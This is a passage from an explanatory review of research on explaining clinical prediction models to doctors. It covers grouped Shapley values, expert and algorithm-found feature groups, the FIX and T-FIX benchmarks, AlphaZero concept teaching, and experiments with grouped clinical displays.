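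The GPs moved to a different point on the referral scale in 808 of 3,140 responses (26%), but switched between referring and not referring in only 95 (3%). The score changed their risk estimates more than their decisions. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (2022) reports that GPs gave the algorithm's estimate and their own about equal weight on average (a weight of advice of about 0.5).

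Appropriate decisions rose from 63% to 68%. The researchers defined an appropriate decision as referring a patient when QCancer estimated the risk at 3% or more, the threshold in national guidance, and not referring below that. A GP who moved towards the algorithm was therefore likely to score better even where the algorithm was wrong. About two-thirds of the gain came from cases in which the GP had answered "uncertain" before or after seeing the score, because the researchers counted that answer as inappropriate. The improvement shows that GPs applied the threshold more consistently, but it does not show that they would find more cancers.

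GPs were more willing to change their minds when the algorithm's estimate was higher than their own. One wrote that a high score influenced their answers but a low one didn't really. Half of the GPs had also read how researchers developed and validated the algorithm and how accurate it was. They liked the algorithm more than the other half did, but Kostopoulou and colleagues found no effect of this information on the GPs' decisions.

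*Risk prediction algorithms and clinical judgment* (2024) followed up with a chart of how much weight each feature carried in the prediction. According to Rago and colleagues, the chart did not increase uptake of the algorithm's advice either, and it did not raise trust in the algorithm. They suspected that GPs had trouble understanding the chart. It used the model's regression coefficients (the fixed weights in its formula) rather than Shapley values, so the result does not rule out a benefit from a Shapley chart.

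Another possible reason is that the chart explained the risk, but the GPs' disagreement was about what to do. Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025), in *Determinants of Physicians’ Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*, gave 200 GPs nine cases each. After seeing the algorithm's score, the GPs kept their referral answer 75% of the time and their risk category 65% of the time. The strongest predictor of referral was how much they thought referrals benefited patients. GPs who considered a missed cancer much worse than an unnecessary referral also referred more, and the algorithm did not significantly weaken the influence of these values.

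Two GPs can agree that a patient's risk is 2% but disagree about referral because one refers at a lower risk. A contribution chart cannot settle that disagreement, even if both GPs understand it. Showing the referral threshold beside the score would address it more directly. GPs in the 2022 experiment were not told about the 3% threshold, and only four of the 94 who left comments mentioned it.

### Reasons for the wrong antidepressant

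A list of relevant features could make a wrong recommendation more harmful by giving it a plausible medical rationale. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 US clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. Each clinician saw five cases without advice and 12 with a simulated recommendation, which was wrong in a third of the 12. Five specialists had rated the possible drugs for each patient, and a clinician's choice scored 1 if the specialists considered it best, 0.5 if fair and 0 if poor.

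The clinicians saw the advice either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. The placebo explanation was only a statement that the recommendation used the patient's diagnostic codes. The feature-based explanation highlighted four aspects of the patient's history, and the third gave prescribing rules, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia. Without any advice, the clinicians scored 0.357 on average.

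| Explanation | Score with right advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features of the patient | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians did significantly worse with wrong advice and a feature-based explanation than with no advice, but not significantly worse than with the same wrong advice and no explanation. The experiment therefore does not establish that the explanation added to the harm. The evidence that explanations did not protect clinicians is firmer, since no kind of explanation significantly improved their choices when the advice was wrong. The feature-based explanation was also simpler than a Shapley chart and gave no numbers for the size of each contribution.

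Correct advice helped clinicians surprisingly little. The simulated system would have scored 0.667 by itself, but clinicians using its advice scored 0.356, almost the same as without it. Those who described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity, and greater familiarity was associated with slightly lower scores. Clinicians' average confidence in their choices stayed between 3.6 and 3.7 out of 5 whether the advice was right, wrong or absent, so they gave little sign of noticing when it had misled them.

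## Building groups of features that experts recognise

In the three-test example, a developer could score creatinine and urea together as one item, "kidney function", so the doctor reads one familiar bar instead of two short ones. Experts can define such groups, or an algorithm can find them in the data. A developer can also train a model to work with recognisable concepts from the start.

### Kidney function as one player

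Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, apply the Shapley rule to groups in place of single features. The formula stays the same, but the players are now kidney function and lactate, which leaves only two orders:

| Order | Kidney function | Lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney function, lactate | 8 | 16 |
| Lactate, kidney function | 14 | 10 |
| **Average** | **11** | **13** |

The two kidney tests alone raise the prediction by 8 percentage points, from 10% to 18%. When the model already has lactate, they raise it by 14 percentage points, from 20% to 34%.

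Adding the separate contributions of creatinine and urea gives 10.67, whereas treating them as one group gives 11. The difference comes from the orders in which lactate is added between the two kidney tests. Lactate adds 10 points when it comes first, 14 when the model already has one kidney test and 16 when it has both. This increase reflects an interaction, because this model assigns extra risk to high lactate in a patient with failing kidneys. The 14 points lactate gets in the in-between orders are more than 13, the midpoint of 10 and 16. Grouping the kidney tests removes those orders, so lactate's average falls from 13.33 to 13.

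A doctor would see the following:

| Before grouping | After grouping |
|---|---|
| Lactate +13.33 | Lactate +13 |
| Creatinine +5.33 | Kidney function +11 |
| Urea +5.33 | |

Lactate still ranks first, but it no longer looks two and a half times as important as anything else. A respiratory rate worth 7 points would rank above either kidney test alone but below the kidney function group.

Jullum and colleagues prove that scoring a group directly gives the same result as summing its features' separate contributions if the model adds up a separate term for each group and the groups are statistically independent. They say real data rarely meet these conditions. They prefer scoring the group directly, partly because it is much faster. Sorting 50 features into five groups, for example, cuts the number of terms in the formula by a factor of more than ten trillion. *Explaining a Series of Models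 by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) instead treats the sum as the natural score for a group.

*Understanding Learned Models by Identifying Important Features at the Right Resolution* (2018) proposes erasing every diagnosis in a group from patients' records and measuring how much worse the model predicts. Removing one of two kidney tests from a patient's record lowers the score by only 4 points, because the other test makes up for it, but removing both lowers it by 14. Someone who tested the features one at a time would wrongly conclude that kidney function hardly mattered to the model's predictions.

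### Groups that experts fix in advance

The simplest way to group features is by their meaning. Jullum and colleagues sorted 23 facts about car-insurance customers into three groups, covering personal information, track record and the car. For a 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three claims in five years, personal information lowered the predicted chance of a claim, while the track record and the car raised it.

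Hospital data are harder to sort. Sergeev, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Discovery of Feature Groups in Clinical Time Series*, reproduce an expert list that assigns more than 200 intensive-care inputs to organ systems. It puts creatinine, urea and urine output under "renal", as most doctors would. But it puts lactate under "hematologic", with clotting tests and insulin, and blood pressure under "circulatory". A doctor who suspects poor circulation would want lactate and blood pressure together. Adding up the eight contributions from the original table for the patient at 34% gives very different pictures:

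| Group | Doctor who suspects poor circulation | Organ-system list |
|---|---|---|
| Circulation | +15 (lactate, blood pressure, urine output) | +4 (blood pressure, temperature) |
| Blood | none | +8 (lactate) |
| Kidneys | +3 (creatinine) | +5 (creatinine, urine output) |
| Breathing | +5 (respiratory rate, oxygen saturation) | +5 (the same) |
| Other | +1 (age, temperature) | +2 (age) |

Circulation contributes most to the alert in one column and nearly the least in the other, although the model and the patient are the same. The experts drew up the list mainly to organise a model's inputs, so it may be a poor guide to what a display should show. Jullum and colleagues say there is no gold standard for grouping and suggest explaining the same prediction with several groupings.

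With an explainable boosting machine, a developer can score a group of features by adding the heights of its features' curves. For such models, *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) proposes a measure of a group's importance across all patients, and finds it especially useful when features are correlated. In one example, which predicts death after hip replacement, social and economic conditions in a patient's community form a single group.

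A language model can draft the groups when there are too many features to sort by hand. *Causal Predictive Optimization and Generation for Business AI* (2025) describes a sales system in which a language model reads the raw feature names and puts related measures from different periods under one heading. This saves time, but the language model receives only the names, so its groups reflect what the features are called rather than how the prediction model combines them.

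### Groups that an algorithm finds

Sergeev and colleagues also let a model form its own groups while it learned to predict. The model has a set of weights for each input, and a clustering algorithm repeatedly groups inputs with similar weights. On HiRID, a Swiss intensive-care dataset, the best learned groups scored 0.631 for predicting death, compared with 0.627 for the best expert groups and 0.605 for no groups. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the patients who die and raises fewer false alarms.

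The learned groups predicted about as well as the experts' groups but combined the features quite differently. Of the four sets of learned groups that the researchers list for HiRID, three separate urea from creatinine. One of them puts urea with heart rate and oxygen saturation, and creatinine with fluids and markers of inflammation. A medical doctor who helped interpret the groups could make sense of many small ones, such as creatine kinase alone, which may signal muscle breakdown, but the large ones mixed dozens of tests, drugs and vital signs.

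A model can also perform slightly worse when developers build it around groups. In predicting sudden deterioration in a US dataset, the model without groups scored 0.387, while the two with expert groups scored 0.380 and 0.374. The learning algorithm put every input into a single group. Scoring groups after the model is built avoids this loss in performance because it doesn't change the model.

Both the expert groups and these learned ones are the same for every patient. *Explanation Beyond Individual Features* (Cheong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes FlexGPC, a method that combines groups differently for each patient. It first learns a set of groups, each a list of diagnoses and drugs with weights between 0 and 1. For a new patient, a small neural network sets how much of each group to add or subtract. The resulting mask determines how much of each feature reaches the prediction model.

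Subtraction lets the method reuse a group that only partly fits a patient. In one example, a group of cancer and mental-health codes suited a patient with depression, but it also contained codes for pancreatic cancer and a secondary lung cancer, neither of which the patient had. The method removed these two codes by subtracting another group that contained both.

Cheong and colleagues tested FlexGPC on 6,453 patients with at least two hospital admissions. It placed 64.6% of the diagnoses from a patient's next admission among its top 20 predictions, compared with 57.5% for a version without groups and 63.1% for the best competing method. It also selected features more consistently when retrained, scoring 0.882 out of 1 for stability, compared with 0.835 for the best earlier method. That advantage disappeared when the researchers added heavy noise to the data (0.795 against 0.799).

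Neither accuracy nor stability measures whether a doctor would recognise the groups. Doctors have no name for "cancer and mental health, minus certain cancers", so a display would probably have to show the selected diagnoses instead of the groups that produced them.

### Concepts inside a model

Images need grouping even more than blood tests do, because a single pixel means nothing to a radiologist. Developers can train a model that works in two stages. The first stage estimates findings that a radiologist would name, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around a lung, and the second calculates the diagnosis from those estimates alone. A radiologist who disagrees with a finding can correct it and see whether the diagnosis changes. However, experts have to label many training images with findings as well as diagnoses.

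Developers can also search for concepts in a trained model. They collect examples with and without a concept and look for a pattern in the model's internal values that separates the two sets. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) applied this method to a program that had learned chess by playing against itself. The method recovered many human chess concepts, though usually incompletely.

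A model may contain a concept without using it. To test whether AlphaZero used a known chess concept, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, shifted its internal values towards that concept. AlphaZero could then solve more puzzles involving the concept. They also cite evidence that different sets of examples can lead to inconsistent conclusions about a model's concepts, so the choice of examples matters, much as the choice of experts does for fixed groups.

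### Scoring groups against expert knowledge

Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024), in *The FIX Benchmark*, devised a score for how well a set of groups matches what experts know:

FIXScore(Ĝ, x) = (1/d) Σᵢ [ (1/|Ĝ[i]|) Σ ExpertAlign(ĝ, x) ]

Here x is the case, d is its number of features and Ĝ is the set of proposed groups. Ĝ[i] is the set of groups that contain feature i, and |Ĝ[i]| is the number of those groups. ExpertAlign rates one group, ĝ, from 0 to 1. For each feature, the formula averages the ratings of all the groups that contain it, then averages the results over all features. A feature that belongs to no group scores 0.

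If experts have marked the right groups, ExpertAlign compares the proposed group with the expert group it matches best. It divides the number of features in both groups by the number in either.

Suppose experts recognise two groups of features, kidney function (creatinine and urea) and circulation (lactate and blood pressure). An algorithm proposes group A (creatinine and urea) and group B (urea and lactate). Group A matches kidney function exactly, so it rates 1. Group B shares one feature with each expert group. Combining it with either one gives three distinct features, so it rates 1/3.

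| Feature | Proposed groups that contain it | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | A | 1 |
| Urea | A and B | 2/3 |
| Lactate | B | 1/3 |
| Blood pressure | None | 0 |

The FIXScore is the average of the last column, 0.5.

The benchmark has six datasets. Two come from cosmology (maps of matter in the universe and the changing brightness of stars), two from psychology (politeness and emotion in online comments) and two from medicine (chest X-rays and images from gallbladder surgery). Experts helped define a good group of features for each. Cosmologists, for example, look for dense clusters and empty voids, and surgeons look for organs. For the chest X-rays, another model drew the outlines of anatomical structures, so this dataset measures agreement with that model as well as with radiologists' concepts.

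Common methods scored poorly. On chest X-rays, the best one grouped similar-looking neighbouring pixels and scored 0.34, while cutting the image into equal squares scored 0.10. In the surgical images, treating the whole picture as a single group scored 0.46, higher than any method that divided it up. This is partly because the formula gives a group that covers the whole image a rating equal to the share of the image that the largest marked structure fills. Such a group can therefore score well without separating anything.

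### Scoring written reasons

Written explanations have no ready-made groups to compare, so *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to text by checking each explanation against a list of criteria for the task. One criterion for sepsis is that age over 65 makes rapid progression more likely. An explanation could earn credit under this criterion for citing the 71-year-old patient's age, but not for citing an age of 37.

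A language model does the scoring in four steps:

1. It splits the explanation into separate claims and merges repetitions.
2. It gives zero to claims that the patient's data do not support or that do not help to explain the prediction. About 23% of claims failed this step.
3. It collects the remaining claims under the criteria they relate to and rates each collection 1 (complete match), 0.5 (partial) or 0 (none).
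4. It gives each claim the best rating among its collections and averages over all claims.

An explanation with two fully matching claims, one partial match and one invented observation would score 2.5/4, or 0.625.

A language model searched the literature and drafted each list of criteria, which five medical experts, three cosmologists and two psychologists then edited by removing, adding and rewording items. The experts left about 90% of the draft unchanged. The draft may have been good, or the experts may have anchored on it. Havaldar and colleagues did not ask a separate group to write lists unaided, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations. They made the criteria replaceable, so a hospital whose doctors disagree with the list can substitute its own.

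The researchers scored explanations from six language models available in January 2026, which newer models have since overtaken. Depending on the model and the prompt, average scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.92 for emotion but only from 0.30 to 0.56 for sepsis. Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably help. Models whose explanations matched the criteria better were not consistently more accurate, so a doctor should not take an expert-sounding explanation as a sign that the answer is correct.

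An explanation can score high on either benchmark without being faithful to the model. FIXScore compares groups with expert knowledge, and its formula has no term for the model's calculation. T-FIX checks claims against the patient's data and the prediction, but does not alter the inputs to see which ones affected the prediction. A model could reach 34% from the timing of a lactate test, and its explanation could still get the maximum score by listing the textbook signs of sepsis.

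### Hidden effects and misleading names

A group's total can hide contributions that offset each other. The patient's breathing group contributes +5, the sum of +7 for a fast respiratory rate and −2 for a normal oxygen saturation. If the two were +7 and −7, the group's bar would disappear and breathing would look irrelevant. A patient who breathes fast to keep oxygen normal may be tiring, so the doctor needs to see both measurements. Listing each member's contribution under the group's bar would reveal the conflict but lengthen the display.

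A group's name can also suggest reasoning that the model did not do. "Kidney function +11" implies that the model combined creatinine and urea as a kidney specialist would, but the bar could look the same if the model used only creatinine. A developer can check by changing one member of the group at a time and rerunning the model.

The risk is greater when an algorithm forms a group and people name it afterwards. In the work by Sergeev and colleagues, one learned group contained a patient's movement response, height, inspired oxygen and blood glucose, and was named "hypoxia status" (hypoxia is a lack of oxygen). Inspired oxygen fits that name, but height does not. A doctor who saw only the name would assume that the model had used a coherent medical pattern, when it may not have.

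### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's concepts

Explanations restricted to familiar groups leave out useful patterns that a model has found but experts don't know. FIXScore would give such a pattern a lower score, and so would T-FIX if the pattern was missing from its criteria. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether experts could learn such patterns. Chess suits this test because AlphaZero plays better than any human and researchers can check whether a move is good.

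The researchers compared the lines of play that AlphaZero selected with weaker ones it had evaluated, and looked for patterns in its internal values that distinguished the two. They kept a pattern only if examples of it could teach an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero to choose better moves in new positions. This and a related check eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then discarded 27.1% of the remainder because the patterns did not appear more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

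Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts, so the grandmasters had to learn them from the examples. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

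| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated to that square. The detour weakened the opponent's king enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster called the idea clever and improved from zero to two correct answers on four puzzles about that concept.

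The grandmasters may have learned from AlphaZero's solutions to look harder for strange moves in general, rather than learning the individual concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely in players who search for unusual ideas all the time. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped settle the question. The researchers made that comparison when teaching the weaker program, which learned more from examples of a concept than from random positions, but not with the grandmasters.

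The study suggests that experts can learn from a group of cases that nobody can name, which is encouraging for medicine. But the grandmasters studied positions in which AlphaZero was well established as the stronger player. A doctor who finds an unfamiliar pattern in a risk model has no such assurance that the model is better than doctors, and would need evidence from other patients to tell whether the pattern is a real discovery or a quirk of the training data.

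## Does grouping information make experts more accurate?

If a doctor suspects poor circulation in the patient at 34%, a display that groups lactate, blood pressure and urine output saves them from searching for each value and remembering it while looking for the next. The hypothesis behind grouped displays is that experts judge better when information is laid out in their own chunks, because they are less likely to overlook or forget something.

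Saving effort does not guarantee better judgement, though. A doctor who finishes reading a display 30 seconds sooner may spend that time thinking about the patient, or may move on to the next one. People can also prefer a display or find it less tiring without making better decisions. Most studies of grouping measured only some of preference, workload, speed and accuracy, so it matters which of these a result concerns.

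### When to put information close together

The best-known theory of such displays is the proximity compatibility principle, which the psychologists Christopher Wickens and Melody Carswell set out in 1995. According to this principle, data should be close together if people need to combine them, and apart if people need to focus on one item by itself. Measurements that are not near each other on the screen can also count as close if they share a colour, are connected by a line or form a single shape. For example, a rectangle could show heart rate as its width and the amount of blood pumped per beat as its height. Its area would then show how much blood the heart pumps per minute, which a doctor would otherwise have to calculate.

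The rectangle is worse than a plain number for a doctor who only wants the heart rate. The principle predicts this harm whenever a display merges items that someone needs to read separately. If the doctor suspects that a lactate sample was spoiled, a single bar marked "circulation +15" hides the lactate value.

Grouping some items together also separates them from others. For example, a display that lists urine output under circulation makes the kidneys harder to assess. A table of patient data could list urine output in both places, but a chart of contributions that did so would count its points twice. The principle therefore supports grouping most clearly when the designer knows what question the user will ask, and less so when doctors with different hypotheses share one fixed set of groups.

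### An experiment on circulatory shock

In circulatory shock, the blood delivers too little oxygen to the tissues. Causes include blood loss, severe infection and a failing heart, and the right treatment depends on the cause. Doctors usually have to combine several measurements to identify the cause, so if grouping information helps with any task, it should help with this one.

*Impact of integrated graphical display on expert and novice diagnostic performance* (Reese, Del Fiol and colleagues, 2020) compared an integrated graphical display with a conventional one. The experts were intensive-care specialists and fellows (doctors completing intensive-care training), and the novices were first-year residents.

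| | Conventional display | Integrated display | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All participants** | | | |
| Performance score | 82% | 87% | < .001 |
| Time | 3.5 min | 2.9 min | .008 |
| Correct cause of shock | 54% | 67% | .048 |
| **Novices** | | | |
| Performance score | 69% | 86% | < .001 |
| Time | 3.7 min | 2.9 min | .03 |
| Correct cause of shock | 42% | 65% | .02 |
| **Experts** | | | |
| Performance score | 82% | 87% | .09 |
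| Time | 3.3 min | 2.9 min | .28 |
| Correct cause of shock | 67% | 69% | .81 |

Novices were faster and more accurate with the integrated display than with the conventional one, and with it they did about as well as experts. None of the experts' improvements was significant. The overall performance scores are hard to interpret, because the one for the conventional display is 82%, as high as the experts' score, even though novices scored only 69%. These scores may be medians, not averages, so the separate results for novices and experts are more informative.

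One explanation for the difference is that experts already group the measurements themselves, as chess masters group pieces, so the display would have added grouping only for the novices. The results for identifying the cause of shock fit this explanation, since the experts' accuracy barely changed and the novices nearly caught up. The experts had room to improve, because they got about a third of the causes wrong with either display.

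The other explanation is that the experiment had too few experts to detect a real gain. Working backwards from the P values gives a rough margin of error of 17 percentage points around the experts' two-point gain in identifying the cause, so an improvement of 15 points or a decline of ten would fit the data. By the same method, the difference between the novices' and experts' gains could also be due to chance (P is about .10). The experts' five-point gain on the performance score (P = .09) is weak evidence that the display helped them.

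The experiment is therefore good evidence for giving junior doctors the integrated display, but whether the display helps experts is uncertain. The integrated display also showed measurements as graphics instead of numbers, so some of the novices' gain may have come from that rather than from the grouping.

### Other displays for operating theatres and intensive care

*Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine*, a review, describes a test in which 20 anaesthetists took charge of a simulated patient. Ten had a graphic display, and ten had a monitor showing the same variables as numbers. Both groups also had an ordinary commercial monitor.

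In one simulated operation, the patient lost 1.5 litres of blood and the heart muscle ran short of oxygen. The anaesthetists with the graphic display detected and treated the heart problem faster. In the other, the patient reacted severely to mismatched blood, and the graphic display did not help the anaesthetists recognise the reaction sooner. It showed changes in blood vessel resistance that could have pointed to the diagnosis, but they did not notice them. The designers later made those parts of the display more prominent. Even when a display is well organised and contains relevant information, it does not help if the changes are too faint to notice.

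Hospital dashboards have produced clearer gains in speed than in accuracy. *The Impact of Visualization Dashboards on Quality of Care and Clinician Satisfaction* (Khairat, Dukkipati and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 17 articles, several of them on AWARE, an intensive-care display that the Mayo Clinic built on top of its existing records. In a trial that introduced AWARE to groups of staff in stages, the time staff spent gathering data before ward rounds fell from 12 minutes to nine. That saving is useful, but it does not show that the doctors reached better conclusions.

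In an earlier randomised experiment with the same system, participants reportedly worked faster, had a lower workload and made fewer errors. They took between 112 and 145 seconds per patient with the standard record and between 54 and 93 seconds with the new display. The standard record contained about ten times as much data, so the new display may have helped mainly by leaving data out, which works only if nobody needs the missing items. The size of the reduction in errors is also uncertain, because the review's table lists the higher error count under AWARE, which contradicts the review's text. The table's labels are probably swapped.

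Two smaller experiments in the review also measured both speed and accuracy:

- Twelve nurses answered questions using paper versions of an integrated display and a traditional one. They took 26 seconds per question with the integrated display and 42 with the traditional one. The review puts their accuracy at 85.3% and 1.8%, but the second figure is so low that it is probably a misprint.
- Twelve people tested MIVA, which lets clinicians view measurements over different periods. Accuracy averaged 65% with MIVA and 58% without it, a significant difference, but people with MIVA were faster on only two of eight questions.

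A display can also improve recall without any direct evidence that it improves diagnosis. *The Visual Patient Avatar ICU Facilitates Information Transfer of Written Information* compares a conventional monitor with a picture of the patient that shows vital signs and attached equipment. The 50 participants looked at five cases and then answered questions about which vital signs had changed, in which direction, and what equipment the patient had. With the picture, they remembered more of these details correctly, felt more confident and reported a lower workload. But they did not have to diagnose the patient, so their extra confidence was only about what they had seen.

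### Organising records by clinical problem

Most electronic records keep laboratory results, drugs and notes on separate pages. A concept-oriented view puts everything about one clinical problem on one page, so the page on kidney failure would hold the creatinine results, the relevant drugs and the fluid balance. Experts seem to organise cases in a similar way, so this view should work well if familiar groups matter most.

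*Association of Health Record Visualizations With Physicians' Cognitive Load* (Pollack and Pratt, 2020) tested such a view against two others. The participants were 29 senior physicians at Seattle Children's Hospital with an average of 11 years of practice. With each view, they ranked five fictional patients in the order they would see them, read the detailed records and then ranked the patients again.

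The problem view showed each of a patient's problems as a horizontal bar. An algorithm set the bar's length based on the number of tests, drugs and notes, how abnormal the results were, and whether they were getting worse. The activity view was a timeline of everything that happened to the patient in 24 hours. The change view showed each patient as a circle on a grid, further right if more had changed and higher if more was abnormal. A patient who was getting worse would usually appear at the top right.

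The physicians rated their workload on a standard questionnaire from 1 to 100, where lower is better. The workload figures are medians:

| | Activity view | Problem view | Change view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload of finding one patient's information | 48.5 | 36.6 | 30.3 |
| Workload of comparing patients | 39.9 | 43.5 | 29.1 |
| Physicians who liked it best | 5 | 2 | 22 |
| Physicians who ranked patients the same way before and after reading the records | 18 | 9 | 12 |

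The change view's workload was significantly lower than the activity view's for finding information and the problem view's for comparing patients. Its other two advantages were not significant, even though the researchers used one-sided tests, which make significance easier to reach.

The problem view may have done poorly because it did not suit the task. Grouping by problem should help a doctor work out what is wrong with one patient, but these physicians were deciding which of five patients needed them first. The change view put the relevant facts about each patient into a single circle, as the proximity compatibility principle recommends for that decision. The physicians may instead have disliked the algorithm behind the bars more than the grouping. They could not see the scores that determined a bar's length.

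The study did not measure accuracy, because there was no correct order for seeing the patients. The nearest substitute is the last row of the table, since a good overview should lead to a ranking that physicians keep after reading the records. The change view was not the best on this measure, as 17 of the 29 physicians changed their ranking. The differences between the views were not quite statistically significant (P = .054). All three views were new designs, so the study also can't show whether any of them is better than an ordinary record.

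### Laboratory results sorted by whether they are normal

Grouping can also fail to help when the groups follow a rule unrelated to the decision. Fraccaro, Vigo and colleagues (2018), in *Presentation of laboratory test results in patient portals*, compared three ways of showing 28 test results. The first showed each result on a tile with its normal range. The second added a coloured bar showing where the result fell relative to that range. The third separated results outside the normal range from those inside it. The second and third also marked abnormal results in red.

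The participants were 20 people with kidney transplants, not doctors. Most had lived with the transplant for years and had regular blood tests, so they knew more than a typical layperson, but the study is only indirect evidence about experts. Each participant made nine judgements, one on a low-risk, one on a medium-risk and one on a high-risk case in each of the three versions. They chose whether to call the doctor at once, arrange an appointment within four weeks or wait for the next routine visit. A kidney specialist designed the cases.

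| Correct choices | Plain | In context | Grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 14 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Medium risk | 6 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| High risk | 11 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| All cases | 52% | 55% | 45% |

The grouped version had the lowest accuracy, but none of the differences was significant. With only 60 choices per version, the study could have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

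The design of the cases suggests why sorting results by normality would help little. The right choice depended mainly on potassium, creatinine and a related measure of kidney function. In the high-risk cases all three were far outside the normal range, but in the medium-risk cases only the kidney results were abnormal, so the grouped version separated them from potassium and put them among other abnormal results that mattered less. People with long-term illnesses often have results slightly outside the normal range that need no action.

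The eye-tracking data fit this explanation. Participants who never underestimated the need for action made a median of 11 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot), compared with 32 for the others. Fraccaro and colleagues suggest that they knew which tests were relevant and looked straight at them. Putting those tests in a group called "kidney function and potassium" might have helped the other participants, but the researchers did not try this.

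### The cost of unfamiliar concepts

All of these displays showed information about patients. Researchers at Harvard and Google Brain instead ran two sets of experiments on how the structure of a model's explanation affects the people using it. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed results from 452 online workers, and *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) analysed results from another 367.

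Participants read that a machine-learning system had determined which meals or medicines suited various aliens, a fictional subject chosen so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The explanation was a set of rules that the researchers had written by hand to resemble a model's. In the 2018 experiments, participants checked whether a recommendation followed from the rules. In 2019, participants also had to predict the recommendation and say whether changing one fact about the alien would affect whether the recommendation was right.

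The researchers varied the number of lines, the number of new concepts and how often the same conditions appeared. A new concept was a name for a combination of conditions. For example, one line might define "windy" as "checking the news or coughing", and a later line might list what the alien eats when it is windy. The alternative version never used the word "windy", and the later line contained "checking the news or coughing" in full.

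| Effect on response time | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra line | 3.3 to 3.8 seconds longer | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds longer |
| Each extra concept | 4.6 to 8.4 seconds longer | 5.9 to 6.0 seconds longer |
| Each repetition of a condition | 2.1 to 2.4 seconds longer | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds longer |
| Writing concepts out instead of naming them | 11.8 to 15.3 seconds shorter | 7.9 to 13.0 seconds shorter |

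Each range covers both the meal and medicine versions. The effect of repetition in 2019 was not significant. The researchers had expected named concepts to save time because they make the rules shorter, but people were faster when they could read the whole condition in one place.

This result does not necessarily count against grouping for experts, who already know what their chunks contain. A doctor knows what "kidney function" covers, but participants in these experiments did not know beforehand that coughing meant "windy", so they had to look up the definition and hold it in mind. They also needed every concept to reach the answer. The better lesson for a clinical display is that a group slows users down if they have to learn what it contains, as with groups that an algorithm finds and nobody recognises.

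The experiments provide little evidence about accuracy. In 2019, none of the changes to the explanations significantly affected it. In the 2018 medicine version, accuracy fell slightly with more lines and rose slightly with more concepts, but neither pattern recurred the following year. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed and excluded those who failed the practice questions, so a harder explanation would mostly slow participants down. A correct answer also showed only that someone had followed the rules correctly, not that they could tell good advice from bad.

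### What clinicians prefer in a grouped explanation

Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020), in *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, asked clinicians about grouped Shapley values. Their model used 146 features to estimate the risk that a child in intensive care would die in hospital. Many of these features were based on the same measurements. The features for creatinine, for example, could include its latest value and its rise since the lowest value, so a chart of single features could list creatinine several times.

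Twenty-one nurses and doctors in Pittsburgh discussed five prototypes in three focus groups. Some prototypes showed single features, and others combined all the features from one laboratory test or vital sign. The prototypes also differed in whether they arranged the bars by effect on risk or by type of assessment, and in how much the user could adjust.

Participants in every role preferred combined features because these took less effort to read, but participants disagreed about most other aspects of the display. Nurses tended to want a simple, fixed display organised by type of assessment, with information they could act on, while physicians wanted to explore the data. The final design therefore starts with one bar per test or vital sign and shows the single features when the user points at a bar. Selecting a bar also shows the measurements over time and marks the values that the model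 used.

Showing details on demand is a sensible way to avoid the harm that the proximity compatibility principle predicts, because doctors can still look up a single value. Clinicians in the focus groups used the raw measurements to look for errors and outliers, which a group total would have hidden. In *Using Clinical Data Visualizations in Electronic Health Record User Interfaces* (Cheng and Senathirajah, 2023), 15 medical students diagnosed patients from a circular chart. Most liked the quick overview, but 12 also wanted the numbers, to judge how severe a problem was. All the students used the same chart, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the chart improved their diagnoses.

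Clinicians still needed facts from outside the model when information was grouped. The Pittsburgh clinicians pointed out that a low consciousness score means little if the child is sedated. The focus groups recorded what clinicians said they wanted, but no one measured their decisions.

In *CHiRPE*, a more recent study, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected ratings for several levels of grouping. Their system reads transcripts of psychiatric interviews and classifies whether young people are at high risk of psychosis. Shapley values on single words are hard to use here, because it is difficult to infer a symptom from a word out of context. The interview covers 15 symptom areas, such as suspiciousness and ideas of guilt, so the researchers averaged the values within each area. They also generated text about the areas that contributed most.

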